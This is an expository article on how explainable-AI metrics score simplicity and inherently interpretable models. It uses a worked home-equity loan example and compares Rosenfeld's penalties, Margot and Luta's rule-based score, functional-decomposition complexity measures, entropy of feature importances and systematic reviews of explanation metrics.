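# Should explainable-AI metrics favour simpler, inherently interpretable models?

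## Explanations, simple models and how they are scored

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people. A machine-learning model turns facts about a case (its features) into a prediction, and an algorithm sets the model's details by fitting it to past cases. Banks use such models to decide on loans, and courts use them to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Some of these models are small enough for a person to read. For the many that are not, researchers have built separate methods that produce an explanation afterwards.

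There are many ways to explain a model, so researchers need a way to tell good explanations from bad ones. One proposal is a score that rises as the explanation gets shorter, or that favours models people can understand without a separate explanation. Researchers disagree about whether such scores measure anything that matters to the people who receive the explanations.

### One loan, two models

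Suppose a bank has to decide on an application for a home equity line of credit, a loan secured on the applicant's house. The applicant has no late payments, card balances at 45 percent of her limits, a risk score of 71 from an outside agency (higher is safer), six recent credit inquiries (requests by lenders to see her file) and 25 accounts in good standing. The bank's first model is a list of five rules. The computer works down the list and stops at the first rule that fits:

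1. If any payment was 90 days late in the past two years, decline.
2. If card balances exceed 80 percent of the limits, decline.
3. If the outside risk score is 76 or more, approve.
4. If there were more than four credit inquiries in the past six months, decline.
5. If at least 23 accounts are in good standing, approve.

If no rule fits, the bank declines. Rules 1 and 2 do not apply to this applicant, her score is too low for rule 3, and the bank declines her under rule 4. She can trace this by hand. She can also see that with two fewer inquiries she would have reached rule 5, and the bank would have approved her.

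A model of this form is a rule list, which *Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019) defines as an ordered list of if-then rules. Rule lists are *inherently interpretable models*, meaning that people can read them directly and each model is its own explanation. Small decision trees, which are flowcharts of tests, are also inherently interpretable. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* that nobody can interpret a rule in an ordered list without the rules before it. For example, Rule 5 looks generous on its own, but it applies only to people whom the first four rules have left undecided.

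This list is invented, but real ones can be even shorter. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, ran a public challenge on about 10,000 applications for home equity credit, and a team from IBM Research won it with two rules, which *TED* (2018) gives in full. The first predicts repayment for people with at least 23 satisfactory accounts, an outside risk score of at least 70 and card balances of at most 63 percent of their limits. The second predicts repayment for people with fewer accounts, a score of at least 76 and balances of at most 78 percent. *AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2021), IBM's own account of the entry, reports an accuracy of 72 percent, compared with about 74 percent for the best model of any kind.

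The bank's second model is a random forest, a type of ensemble that combines the answers of many decision trees into one. *RuleExplorer* (2024) describes a forest for credit-card approval that has 200 trees and 7,085 rules, although the dataset covers only 690 applicants. Suppose the bank's forest is equally large and also declines the applicant. Each step inside it is a simple comparison, but no one can keep thousands of them in mind and work out how they combine. The forest is therefore a *black-box model*, one whose workings people cannot follow.

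Under the definition Rudin uses in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), a model can be a black box because it is too complex to understand or because it is secret. Secrecy is common in lending. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) notes that the credit models of both Equifax and Wells Fargo are proprietary. If the bank kept its five-rule list secret, the list would be a black box to the applicant too, even though it would be easy to read.

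### Reading a model and being told about it

The bank runs a second program on the forest to give the applicant a reason. Popular choices are LIME, which fits a simple weighted sum to the model's behaviour around one case, and SHAP, which assigns each feature a share of the prediction. The program returns three features in order of importance: recent credit inquiries, card balances, and age of the oldest account. This is a *post-hoc explanation*, which means that a separate method produces it after training and it may not match how the model works.

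The applicant now has a different kind of knowledge. She can't work out from three feature names how many inquiries would have been acceptable, or whether fewer inquiries alone would have been enough. She was able to read the rule list itself, whereas she has been given only a description of the forest. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, expresses this difference as two questions: "how does the model work?" and "what else can the model tell me?"

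The reasons an applicant is given can also depend on choices that have nothing to do with the model. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) simulates a declined applicant who had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53 percent of her available credit. The delinquency was the main reason for her low standing when she was compared with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed. With the same model, her card debt became the main reason when she was compared with people who had passed despite similar delinquencies and who used 27 percent of their credit on average. Such choices matter legally in the United States, where Regulation B, a federal rule on credit, requires a lender's reasons to relate to the factors it actually considered or scored. The official guidance on the rule describes more than one acceptable comparison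 group.

Even readable models leave some choice about what to tell people. For another two-rule model of the same FICO data, *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions* (2020) lists seven minimal reasons for a denial. But anyone who has the two rules can check each of these reasons.

Some post-hoc methods supply a second model rather than just a list of features. The bank could fit a small decision tree to the forest's decisions and show the applicant that tree. This is a *surrogate model*, a simple model that imitates a black box and serves as its explanation. A natural measure of a surrogate is its *fidelity*, or how closely it matches what the black box does. Guidotti and colleagues compute fidelity the same way as accuracy, but with the forest's answers in place of the true outcomes. If the small tree and the forest agree on 900 of 1,000 applicants, fidelity is 90 percent.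 A surrogate can therefore score well by copying the forest's mistakes, and, as Rudin points out, it can match the forest's answers while relying on different features.

The bank may wonder whether it needs the forest. The *Rashomon set* is the set of all models in a given class whose error is within a small margin of the best. In the FICO challenge, the best model was wrong for about 26 percent of applicants and the two rules for 28 percent. If the class includes both, the two rules are in the set with a margin of two percentage points but not with a margin of one. A lender that finds a short rule list in a Rashomon set with a small margin gives up little accuracy by using it.

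### Three levels of evaluation

To find out which of its two explanations is better, the bank could use the standard framework from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which sorts evaluations into three levels according to who takes part and what they do.

*Application-grounded evaluation* has real users do the real task. The bank would have its own loan officers decide applications with the help of each model and check whether they caught more errors or discriminated less. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the results with how well people do when another person explains the case to them. Much of this evaluation concerns *reliance*, meaning how far people follow a model's advice. Reliance is appropriate when they follow good advice and reject bad advice. Suppose the applicant's six inquiries all came from one week of shopping around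 for a mortgage. A loan officer who sees that the decision came from rule 4 could recognise that the inquiries were harmless and overrule the model. The bank would have to watch loan officers to learn whether they actually do this.

Experiments of that sort are slow and need people whose time is expensive. *Human-grounded evaluation* still uses people but simplifies the task so that lay participants can do it. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict what the model will decide when given an explanation and a new applicant, or say what would have to change for the model to approve a declined applicant. The prediction task measures *simulatability*, how well a person can predict a model's output for a given input.

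Some authors instead treat simulatability as a property of the model, which can cause confusion. Billa (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, calls a model simulatable if a person can reasonably inspect all of it and calculate its output, and limits the depth of decision trees to keep them simulatable. The limit is a sensible guess about what people can manage, but it doesn't measure how well they actually do.

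FICO made a measurement of this kind. According to Arya and colleagues, the company gave data scientists with knowledge of the field each entry's explanations and asked them to predict the model's output. Accuracy counted for 70 percent of the score and speed for 30 percent, and the two-rule model came first. The test falls between the first two levels, since the participants were experts but were not making loans. FICO did not publish the scores, so the winning margin is unknown.

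The third level, *functionally-grounded evaluation*, involves no human participants. The researcher computes a formal property, such as the number of rules, that is meant to indicate how good an explanation is. This kind of score is an *automatic metric*. The first two levels instead use *user studies*, which measure what people understand, decide or report when they see an explanation. A *simplicity metric* is an automatic metric that rewards small size, whether that means few rules, few features or importance scores concentrated on a few features.

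Doshi-Velez and Kim consider automatic metrics most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the type of model, and possibly also when a method is immature or when experiments on people would be unethical. They leave open the question of which metrics suit which real tasks. It is also not obvious how to rank two kinds of simple model, such as one that uses few features and one that reasons from a few typical examples.

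User studies also have a weakness, because people are poorly placed to judge fidelity, or whether an explanation is true to the model. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) call evaluation with people the gold standard for whether explanations help people, but they argue for testing fidelity separately. If the forest's summary put the applicant's postcode at the top, a loan officer could not tell whether the forest was using her postcode or the explanation program had gone wrong. An explanation can also be convincing but false. So a bank that wants explanations that are both true and useful will probably need more than one kind of measurement.

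### What a rule count settles in advance

The choice of metric can decide which model wins. If the bank's data team scores its two models by counting rules, the list wins because it has 5 and the forest has 7,085, even though no loan officer or applicant has used either one yet. *Better Metrics for Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Rosenfeld, 2021) includes a rule count of this sort among its four proposed metrics.

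Now suppose the team counts only what it shows the applicant. The list has five rules and the forest's summary has three features, so the forest scores better. Neither model has changed, but the team is now counting what is in the explanation instead of what is in the model. This switch is easy to miss because the rule list is its own explanation.

A user study could agree with either ranking, find no difference between the two, or give different results for different users. Guidotti and colleagues suggest that people facing an imminent disaster need a simple explanation, while someone processing a loan with more time might prefer a longer and more exhaustive one. They present this as plausible, not as an experimental result, but a plain rule count doesn't account for such differences.

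### Shorter, or its own explanation?

The two rankings differ because "simple" covers two separate questions: whether a shorter explanation should score higher, and whether a model that needs no separate explanation should score higher. The five-rule list does well on both counts, which makes the two questions easy to confuse.

A fully grown decision tree that puts every applicant through twelve yes-or-no tests has 4,096 (2^12) endpoints, and each path to an endpoint is a rule. The tree is its own explanation, so it needs no second program to explain it and raises no problem of fidelity, but it is long. Rosenfeld, who favours transparent models, doubts that anyone would call a tree with thousands of rules explainable. Lipton goes further and suggests that a deep tree or an unwieldy rule list could be less transparent than a compact neural network (a model built from layers of weighted sums).

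Any one applicant meets only twelve of the tree's tests, so the explanation of her decision can be short even if the whole tree is large. Lipton distinguishes the size of a model from the length of the path a single case takes through it. A regulator looking for discrimination needs the whole tree, but the applicant may be satisfied with her path.

The opposite case is a three-feature summary of a large neural network, which is very short but is not the model itself. A metric that rewards brevity will favour the summary over the tree, while one that rewards models for being their own explanation will favour the tree.

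The distinction also affects what an experiment can show. Comparing a five-rule list with a fifty-rule list tests only the effect of length, since each list is its own explanation. Comparing the five-rule list with the forest and its three-feature summary changes the model, the kind of explanation and the length at once. If people did better with the list, researchers could not tell which change had helped them.

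Supporters of simplicity-based scoring, including Rosenfeld, argue that the best explanation is the logic the model actually uses, stated in few rules and features. They think metrics should reward models for providing it. They add that a score computed without participants avoids the confirmation bias that can enter a user study when its designers want their own explanation to succeed.

Critics reply that explanations are meant to help people, and that counting rules or features does not measure what people understand or decide. They argue that a simplicity metric should rank explanations only for tasks where experiments with people have shown that simpler explanations work better.

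## Metrics that reward simplicity and inherent interpretability

Rosenfeld labels his four metrics D, R, F and S. D compares the performance of two models, R counts rules, F counts features, and S measures how stable an explanation is when the training data change slightly. R, F and S work as penalties, which an evaluator subtracts from a model's accuracy, or another performance measure, for surplus rules, surplus features or instability. D works more like a test that a black-box model has to pass. Rosenfeld published the metrics in a conference track for speculative ideas and reports no experiment on them, so the numbers in his examples only illustrate the arithmetic.

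### What a black box has to gain

D addresses whether a black box is needed. Rosenfeld imagines a company whose black-box system detects cancer with 99.5 percent accuracy, while a transparent model, his term for an inherently interpretable one, reaches 95.5 percent. The company has to decide how large a lead would make up for the lost transparency. The black box's four-point lead is enough if the company requires two points, but if it requires five, it should use the transparent model. If the company then finds a model with specially constructed features that reaches 99 percent, the lead shrinks to half a point, and the company could justify keeping the black box only if it required no more than that.

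The paper is inconsistent about what D is. Rosenfeld uses δ (delta) both for the measured gap in accuracy and for the smallest gap that would justify the black box. For instance, he states that δ must be below 0.04 to justify using the cancer system. That makes sense if δ is the company's threshold. If δ were the measured gap, a black box would be justified only when it was barely more accurate than the alternative.

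The paper also defines D in two ways. When Rosenfeld first lists his metrics, D is the difference in performance between the agent (the AI system) and the logic presented as its explanation. Later it is the difference between the black box and the best transparent model anyone has found. Suppose a bank's forest is right for 97 percent of applicants, a small tree that imitates the forest is right for 92 percent, and a small tree trained directly on the true outcomes is right for 96 percent. D is then five points under the first definition and one point under the second. The five-point gap suggests that the bank is showing applicants a poor imitation of its forest, while the one-point gap suggests that it could replace the forest with the second tree and lose little accuracy.

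Neither version of D measures fidelity, because D depends on how often each model is right, not on how often the models agree. If two models are each wrong about 100 of 1,000 applicants, and these are different applicants, the models have the same accuracy but give opposite answers in 200 cases. Rosenfeld is therefore mistaken to write that two models are equivalent when δ is zero. The mistake matters most for legal, ethical or safety purposes, where he argues that any gap above a trivial size means the explanation probably has no value. A surrogate could pass that test and still contradict the black box for one applicant in five.

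Bank supervisors in the euro area already ask for a comparison like D. In July 2025, the European Central Bank (ECB) revised its guide to internal models, which banks use to calculate how much capital they must hold. The revision added a section on machine learning that aims to ensure that such models perform well enough to justify their complexity. In the current edition, the ECB (2026) expects banks to give reasons for a model's complexity and to weigh it against the gain in performance and against business goals such as efficient decision-making. The section on complexity sets no minimum gain. The ECB does not insist on readable models either, since it expects banks to use explainability tools where the link between inputs and outputs is not straightforward.

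### Penalties for rules, features and instability

R subtracts the following amount from a model's performance:

penalty = λ · L, where L = max(size − c, 0)

Here size is the number of rules, c is the number of rules exempt from the penalty (1 by default), and λ (lambda) is the penalty for each further rule. In Rosenfeld's example, an explanation has five rules and λ is 0.005. Four of the rules are penalized, so the total penalty is 0.02. If the evaluator sets c to 5, the penalty starts with the sixth rule. Rosenfeld justifies the penalty with Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer simpler explanations.

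It is unclear which rules to count, because Rosenfeld refers in the same paragraph to the number of rules in the agent's model and the number in the explanation. If the bank counts all 7,085 rules in its forest at λ = 0.005, the penalty is about 35, which no gain in accuracy could offset because accuracy can't exceed 1. If the bank counts only the rules it shows people, the penalty for a five-rule surrogate of the same forest is 0.02.

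F uses the same formula with the number of input features in place of the number of rules. For both metrics, Rosenfeld suggests that c might be around seven, based on the psychologist George Miller's estimate of how many pieces of information people can process at once, though he wants further studies for particular tasks. He would also count a constructed feature as one feature if the intended users understand it as well as the raw ones. For example, an edge in a picture would be one feature, even though it consists of many pixels. A bank could merge 20 payment records into one "payment discipline" index and reduce F by 19, but it would have to ask its loan officers whether they understand the index as well as they understand a missed payment.

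S replaces the count with a measure of similarity:

penalty = λ · (1 − similarity)

The evaluator draws slightly different samples from the training data, produces an explanation from each and compares the explanations. Rosenfeld suggests Jaccard similarity as one option, which is the number of items two explanations share divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose one sample yields credit inquiries, card balances and age of the oldest account as the top three features, and another yields inquiries, balances and number of accounts. The explanations share two of four features, so their similarity is 0.5, and with λ = 0.02 the penalty is 0.01.

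An explanation can also be too stable. Rosenfeld describes a test in which researchers randomly shuffle all the outcomes in the training data. If the explanation stays the same afterwards, it can't depend on the data and is worthless.

All three penalties contain a λ, but the same value has very different effects in each. At λ = 0.005, the penalty is half a percentage point for every surplus rule, but only half a point in total for an explanation that changes completely from sample to sample. Combining the metrics into a composite score, as Rosenfeld suggests, will probably require a separate λ for each one.

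### How λ and c decide the winner

λ is an exchange rate between accuracy and rules. A bank that sets it at 0.005 is declaring that it would give up half a percentage point of accuracy, or five more wrong decisions per 1,000 applicants, to remove one rule.

In an invented example, model A has 95.5 percent accuracy and 5 rules, and model B has 97 percent accuracy and 12 rules. Each model's score is its accuracy minus the R penalty.

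| λ | c | Score of A | Score of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1 | 0.935 | 0.915 | A |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.951 | 0.959 | B |
| 0.0025 | 1 | 0.945 | 0.9425 | A |
| 0.0025 | 7 | 0.955 | 0.9575 | B |
| 0.005 | 12 | 0.955 | 0.970 | B |

With c = 1, model B is penalised for seven more rules than model A but is 1.5 percentage points more accurate. The extra penalty equals 0.015 when λ is about 0.0021, so A wins above that value and B wins below it. With c = 12, neither model is penalised, so B wins at any λ. The two rows with λ = 0.0025 have different winners, though both use values of c that Rosenfeld mentions, the default of 1 and the "magical number" of around 7.

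Rosenfeld suggests setting λ through theory or user studies. A bank could, for example, measure how many more mistakes its loan officers make with each additional rule. The metric was supposed to make this kind of study unnecessary, but the bank might have to run it only once. If the resulting λ held for other models used by the same people on the same task, the bank could score hundreds of candidate models without recruiting more participants. However, a value found for one group of loan officers might not hold for applicants or regulators, and Rosenfeld provides no values from actual studies.

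### The case for leaving users out

Rosenfeld calls user studies the "gold standard" (his quotation marks) but questions them because they are relatively hard to run and open to confirmation bias. He also cites an experiment with 3,800 participants in which, by his account, more detailed explanations made people perform worse.

His main worry is low fidelity. Following Rudin, he asks what a study of the surrogate evaluates if the surrogate uses different logic from the black box, and why it shouldn't replace the black box if it uses the same logic. His example is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to a neural network. Researchers have found that these maps often look the same regardless of the input. A radiologist could be satisfied with such a map without learning anything about why the system reported a tumour.

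This is a good argument for measuring fidelity, but a weaker one for counting rules or features. R does not penalise a one-rule explanation that is completely false. Rosenfeld would presumably rely on D to detect it, but D can fail to do so because a false explanation may have the same accuracy as the model.

Rosenfeld also claims that his metrics cannot suffer from confirmation bias, since they do not depend on the task or the explanation method. Wachowiak, Celiktutan and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Evaluation Methods and Metrics for Explanations in Human–Robot Interaction*, object that researchers still choose which criterion to use, how to set its parameters and how much weight to give it, and that these choices are very subjective. In the invented example, a team that hopes model A will win can set λ at 0.005, a team that prefers model B can set c at 12, and both can report a number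 that looks objective. The bank could stop people from choosing values to suit a favourite by fixing λ and c before it trains any models, although this would not make the values correct.

It is even debatable whether metrics should penalise complexity or simplicity. Wachowiak and colleagues cite research in which people preferred complex explanations with several causes, and conclude that neither simple nor complex explanations should be favoured universally.

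Rosenfeld compares his metrics to the NASA-TLX and the System Usability Scale, two established measures of workload and ease of use. Both are standardised, as he seems to want his metrics to be, but their scores come from questionnaires that people fill in after using a system.

### Ranking models that people can already read

Margot and Luta (2020) also build simplicity into their metric. *A New Method to Compare the Interpretability of Rule-based Algorithms* proposes a three-part score that applies only to models made of rules or trees, so every model it compares is at least nominally readable.

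Predictivity compares the model's error with that of a crude baseline:

predictivity = 1 − (model's error ÷ baseline's error)

For yes-or-no outcomes, the baseline always predicts the more common answer. If 20 percent of borrowers default, the baseline predicts repayment for everyone and is wrong 20 percent of the time. A model that is wrong 15 percent of the time then has a predictivity of 0.25.

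Stability compares the rules that the same algorithm learns from two separate samples:

stability = 2 × (rules found in both sets) ÷ (rules in one set + rules in the other)

Two samples rarely produce exactly the same cut-off, such as a risk score of 76, so Margot and Luta first group the values of each numerical feature into bins and then treat cut-offs in the same bin as equal.

For simplicity, they add up the number of conditions in all of a model's rules and compare the total with that of the simplest competitor:

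simplicity = (lowest total among the competitors) ÷ (model's total)

Counting conditions instead of rules can reverse the ranking of two models. IBM's two rules for the FICO data have three conditions each, six in total, while the bank's list has five rules with one condition each, five in total. IBM's rules do better on R, but Margot and Luta's formula gives the list a simplicity of 1 and IBM's rules 0.83. This count understates the list's complexity, because every rule after the first also depends on those above it. If the evaluator writes out those hidden conditions, the list has 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 conditions, so its simplicity drops to 0.4 and that of IBM's rules rises to 1. Margot and Luta acknowledge a related problem, which is that their formula gives 100 rules with one condition each the same score as one rule with 100 conditions.

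The final score is a weighted sum of the three parts. Margot and Luta give each part a weight of one third and apply the score to five algorithms on six datasets with numerical outcomes. On the Machine dataset, the RuleFit algorithm has the highest predictivity, at 0.95, but its stability is 0.27 and its simplicity 0.02. SIRUS has the lowest predictivity of the five, at 0.46, but its stability is 1.0 and its simplicity 0.25. SIRUS comes first overall, with 0.57 compared with 0.41 for RuleFit. With weights of 0.8 for predictivity and 0.1 for each of the others, RuleFit would come first with 0.79 and SIRUS last with 0.49.

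Margot and Luta also tried weights based on how much each part varies and report very similar results, so their rankings don't depend on equal weights alone. They leave the best choice of weights to future work. On a separate wine-quality dataset, a decision tree scored 0.71 overall although its predictivity was only 0.13, barely better than always guessing the most common rating. They concede that when models are this inaccurate, the other scores may not be worth looking at.

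Because simplicity is scored relative to the competing models, adding a model can change the order of two existing ones. Suppose the bank's list has a predictivity of 0.3, IBM's rules have 0.4 and the two are equally stable. If only the written conditions count, the list scores higher, since its lead in simplicity (1 to 0.83) is larger than its deficit in predictivity. If the bank then adds a third model with a single condition, simplicity falls to 0.2 for the list and 0.17 for IBM's rules, and IBM's rules overtake the list although neither model has changed. Margot and Luta warn that their score makes sense only within a particular set of algorithms.

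### Scoring how a model behaves

Rules are easy to count in a rule list, but many models have no rules. *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2019) proposes three measures of complexity that an evaluator can calculate for any model by changing the inputs and observing the predictions.

The simplest metric is the number of features the model uses. The evaluator takes a sample of cases, replaces one feature's values with values from other cases, and counts the feature as used if any prediction changes. *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* calls the number of features a popular and often suitable stand-in for complexity, but also calls interpretability and complexity highly subjective terms.

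For the other two measures, Molnar and colleagues split each prediction into parts:

prediction = average prediction + separate effects of the features + interactions

If six credit inquiries lower every applicant's predicted chance of repayment by the same amount, inquiries have a separate effect and no interaction. If they lower it only for applicants with few accounts, there is an interaction, because nobody can state the effect of inquiries without knowing the number of accounts. Interaction strength is the share of the variation in predictions that the separate effects fail to reproduce:

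interaction strength = Σ(prediction − prediction from separate effects alone)² ÷ Σ(prediction − average prediction)²

A value of 0 means that the separate effects account for everything. The remaining measure, main effect complexity, describes the shape of those effects. The evaluator plots each effect as a curve and approximates it with straight segments, adding more until they capture at least 95 percent of the curve's variation. A straight line has a complexity of 1, and a curve that needs more segments scores higher. The model's overall score averages these values, giving more weight to features with larger effects.

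These measures favour models that behave simply, whether or not people can read them. On a dataset about abalone, Molnar and colleagues trained a decision tree with a maximum depth of two. The tree used one feature and was easy to read, but its main effect complexity was 3.0. A support vector machine, which is harder to read, used eight features and scored 1.0. The tree scored higher because its predictions jump at each cut-off, and a jump is harder to approximate with straight segments than a gentle slope. On data about superconductors, a tree of the same depth had an interaction strength of 0.22, close to a random forest's 0.25. Molnar and colleagues acknowledge that their measures ignore a model's structure and can therefore be high for short trees.

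This is less of a defect because they wanted the measures to make post-hoc explanations more reliable. A chart of a feature's average effect can mislead when interactions are strong, since the effect may run in opposite directions for different people. *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models* similarly argues that a model that scores well on a related set of measures can still be complex and need not be inherently interpretable, but should be much easier to explain afterwards.

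Molnar and colleagues also avoid choosing a λ. Using data about white wine, they ran an automated search for models with low error and low values on all three measures. It returned 27 models, each with a different trade-off. The most accurate had an average error of 0.41 on a quality scale from 0 to 10, used 11 features and had an interaction strength of 0.64. A decision tree with four features had an error of 0.59 and an interaction strength of 0.2. This approach lets people see the alternatives before deciding how much accuracy simplicity is worth, but they still have to make that judgement to pick one of the 27.

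### Scoring the explanation alone

In *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020), the complexity score applies only to the explanation. It is for explanations that give each feature an importance score, as SHAP does. The evaluator ignores plus and minus signs and divides each feature's importance by the total, which gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on that add up to 1. Complexity is the entropy of these shares, a standard measure of how evenly something is spread:

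complexity = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Complexity ranges from 0, when one feature has all the importance, to ln d, when d features have equal importance. For three features, the maximum is about 1.10.

The entropy measure can rank explanations differently from a count of features. Suppose an explanation gives one feature 91 percent of the importance and nine others 1 percent each. Its complexity is about 0.50. An explanation with three features and shares of 80, 10 and 10 percent has a complexity of about 0.64, so the ten-feature explanation counts as simpler. This may be reasonable, since a reader can ignore nine tiny contributions. But *What Makes a Good Explanation?* cautions that entropy is convenient to compute and may not match how people think of complexity. It also describes an alternative by Nguyen and Martínez, which counts the fewest important features needed to keep the model's expected loss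 within a set tolerance.

The entropy formula does not account for whether an explanation is true, so a program that always named the applicant's postcode as the only reason would get a perfect score of 0. Bhatt and colleagues therefore measure faithfulness separately. They set groups of features to a baseline value and check whether the model's output changes in line with the importance the explanation gave those features. They also note that a faithful explanation is still complex if it spreads importance evenly across features.

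A model's complexity score can improve without any change to the model. Bhatt and colleagues take explanations from several methods and search for a blend that is no more complex than any of them. A plain average can be more complex than the explanations it combines. If one method gives all the importance to inquiries and another gives it all to card balances, each explanation has a complexity of 0, but their average has a complexity of 0.69, the highest possible for two features. So one of their procedures moves from each explanation towards the average in small steps and takes a step only if complexity falls.

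Islam, Eberle and Ghafoor (2019), in *Towards Quantification of Explainability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, combine properties of the model and of the explanation in one formula:

E = w₁/Nᵢ + w₂/Nₒ + w₃(1 − I)

Nᵢ is the number of pieces of information that go into the model, Nₒ is the number in the explanation, and I is the strength of interactions between features. The weights add up to 1 and are equal by default. Because the formula divides by the number of pieces, removing one raises E more when the explanation is already short. Cutting an explanation from 30 pieces to 29 raises E by about 0.0004, while cutting it from two to one raises E by about 0.17. Rosenfeld's penalty, by contrast, is the same for every surplus rule.

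Islam and colleagues apply the formula to models that predict mortgage bankruptcy. E is 0.1701 with the 30 original features and 0.2539 with seven features that match the "five Cs of credit", a traditional lending checklist (character, capital, capacity, collateral and cycle). When they merge those seven into five new features, one for each C, E rises to 0.2723. They add that applying SHAP to the original model would leave E at 0.17, because SHAP would still show all 30 features.

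But a bank could raise E without changing the model by showing fewer features. If it displayed only SHAP's top three and the interaction strength stayed the same, E would rise to about 0.270, almost as high as with the five constructed features, while 27 of the model's inputs would be hidden. E has no term for accuracy or fidelity that could offset this. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* classes the formula among proxy tasks that do not involve a human, and Islam and colleagues leave studies with people to future work.

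### Which formulas favour a readable model

These formulas differ in whether they give higher scores to shorter explanations and whether they do the same for models that are their own explanations.

| Metric | Does a model gain from being its own explanation? | Can a shorter explanation of the same model raise the score? |
|---|---|---|
| D, black box against its explanation | Yes, because the gap is zero | No, unless the shorter explanation is also more accurate |
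| D, black box against the best transparent model | Yes, unless the black box's lead is large enough | No |
| R and F, counting the model | Only if it is small | No |
| R and F, counting the explanation | Only if it is small | Yes |
| S | No | Not directly |
| Predictivity, stability and simplicity | All competitors are rules or trees | No, because the score applies to the model's own rules |
| Features, interactions and main effects | No | No |
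| Entropy of importance scores | No | Yes |
| Inputs, outputs and interactions (E) | No | Yes |

Only D rewards a model for being its own explanation, and it does so whatever the model's length. A tree with 4,096 endpoints can serve as the transparent alternative as well as a five-rule list can, and D favours the tree if it is more accurate. A bank that wants its model to be both readable and short therefore has to combine D with a count of the model's own rules and decide how many points of accuracy each is worth.

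## Literature surveys of how explainability metrics are chosen

Researchers can publish formulas for scoring explanations without testing them, as Rosenfeld did. Systematic reviews, in which researchers collect papers by a fixed procedure and sort them, give some idea of which metrics other researchers have adopted. But some reviews count papers that propose a metric and others count papers that use one, and the two counts are easy to confuse.

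### How common simplicity metrics are

Dembinsky and colleagues describe their review of automatic metrics as the most comprehensive to date. They searched three databases, most recently in January 2025, and then followed references from paper to paper. They examined 866 papers in full and kept the 362 that proposed a new metric or variant. Many of the 400 or more metrics in these papers were closely related, so the team merged them into 41 groups and sorted the groups by seven properties that a good explanation should have.

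| Property | What it requires | Groups of metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | The explanation reflects how the model really reasons | 18 |
| Plausibility | It fits what people expect | 12 |
| Continuity | Similar cases get similar explanations | 6 |
| Parsimony | It is concise | 5 |
| Coverage | Every case gets an explanation | 2 |
| Consistency | The same case gets the same explanation each time | 2 |
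| Efficiency | It is quick to compute and works for many models | 1 |

Some groups serve two properties, so the numbers add up to more than 41.

Parsimony has only five groups, but one of them, explanation size, is the third largest in the review, with 51 papers. The median group has five. The two larger groups involve comparing explanations with a known right answer (119 papers) and changing the supposedly important features to see whether the prediction changes (75 papers).

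The 51 papers each proposed a way of measuring size. The review left out papers that only applied someone else's metric, so the count shows that many researchers have thought of measuring size, but not how many do it routinely.

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to counting how many researchers measure explanation size. It covers 361 papers from twelve large computer-science conferences between 2014 and 2020, all of which introduced, applied or evaluated an explanation method. Of these, 39 (about 11 percent) measured the size of explanations, while 62 checked explanations against expert knowledge or human annotations. The team did not read appendices, so the true numbers may be somewhat higher.

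### What counts as size

Researchers who measure size agree that shorter is better, but they don't agree on what to count. These are the main options that Dembinsky and colleagues list:

| Explanation | Ways to measure its size |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | Depth, number of nodes (tests and endpoints), or number of endpoints alone |
| Rules | Number of rules, or number of conditions, as an average, total or maximum |
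| Feature scores | Number of features with any importance, number above a threshold, or how concentrated the scores are |
| Text | Number of words or sentences |

The review marks the entry for text as plausible but found no metric of this kind in the literature. However, Nauta and colleagues list text among the kinds of explanation whose size researchers had measured.

The choice can reverse a ranking even within one row of the table. A full decision tree with twelve levels has 4,096 endpoints. A list of 20 rules with one condition each, drawn as a tree, is 20 levels deep but has only 21 endpoints. The tree is simpler if the evaluator measures depth, but the list is simpler by a factor of almost 200 if the evaluator counts endpoints. Similarly, a feature-score explanation with one large score and nine tiny ones has a size of ten if the evaluator counts every feature, but a size of one if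 the evaluator sets a threshold above the tiny scores.

Rosenfeld's count of rules, Margot and Luta's count of conditions and Bhatt and colleagues' entropy formula are all in the same group of 51, although they can rank the simplicity of two explanations differently. The reviews also define the group differently. Nauta and colleagues classify entropy under the complexity of an explanation's features rather than its size, so their count of 39 papers and the later review's count of 51 don't cover quite the same metrics.

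### Models that are their own explanation

Dembinsky and colleagues left directly interpretable models out of their review. The review covers metrics for surrogate models, such as five rules that a bank fits to its forest's decisions. It does not cover the same five rules if the bank fits them to actual repayments and uses them to decide on loans. The review therefore provides good evidence on how researchers score shorter explanations, but almost none on whether they think a model should score higher for needing no separate explanation. None of the seven properties rewards this, as one would expect in a review of explanations for black boxes, so the absence of such a reward doesn't show that researchers have considered and rejected it.

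The review briefly discusses the question, citing a recommendation from Rosenfeld and others to compare a black box with an interpretable model trained on the same data. It agrees that the interpretable model may be preferable if the two perform about equally well. It also recommends testing surrogates against interpretable models trained directly on the data.

Nauta and colleagues do include inherently interpretable models, treating them as explanation methods that also make the predictions. They use twelve properties instead of seven, and one of these, completeness, partly favours such models. Part of completeness is how much of a model's internal reasoning an explanation reveals, and a model that people can read directly reveals all of it by definition. But researchers often describe this without measuring it, so it rarely produces a number that could raise a model's score.

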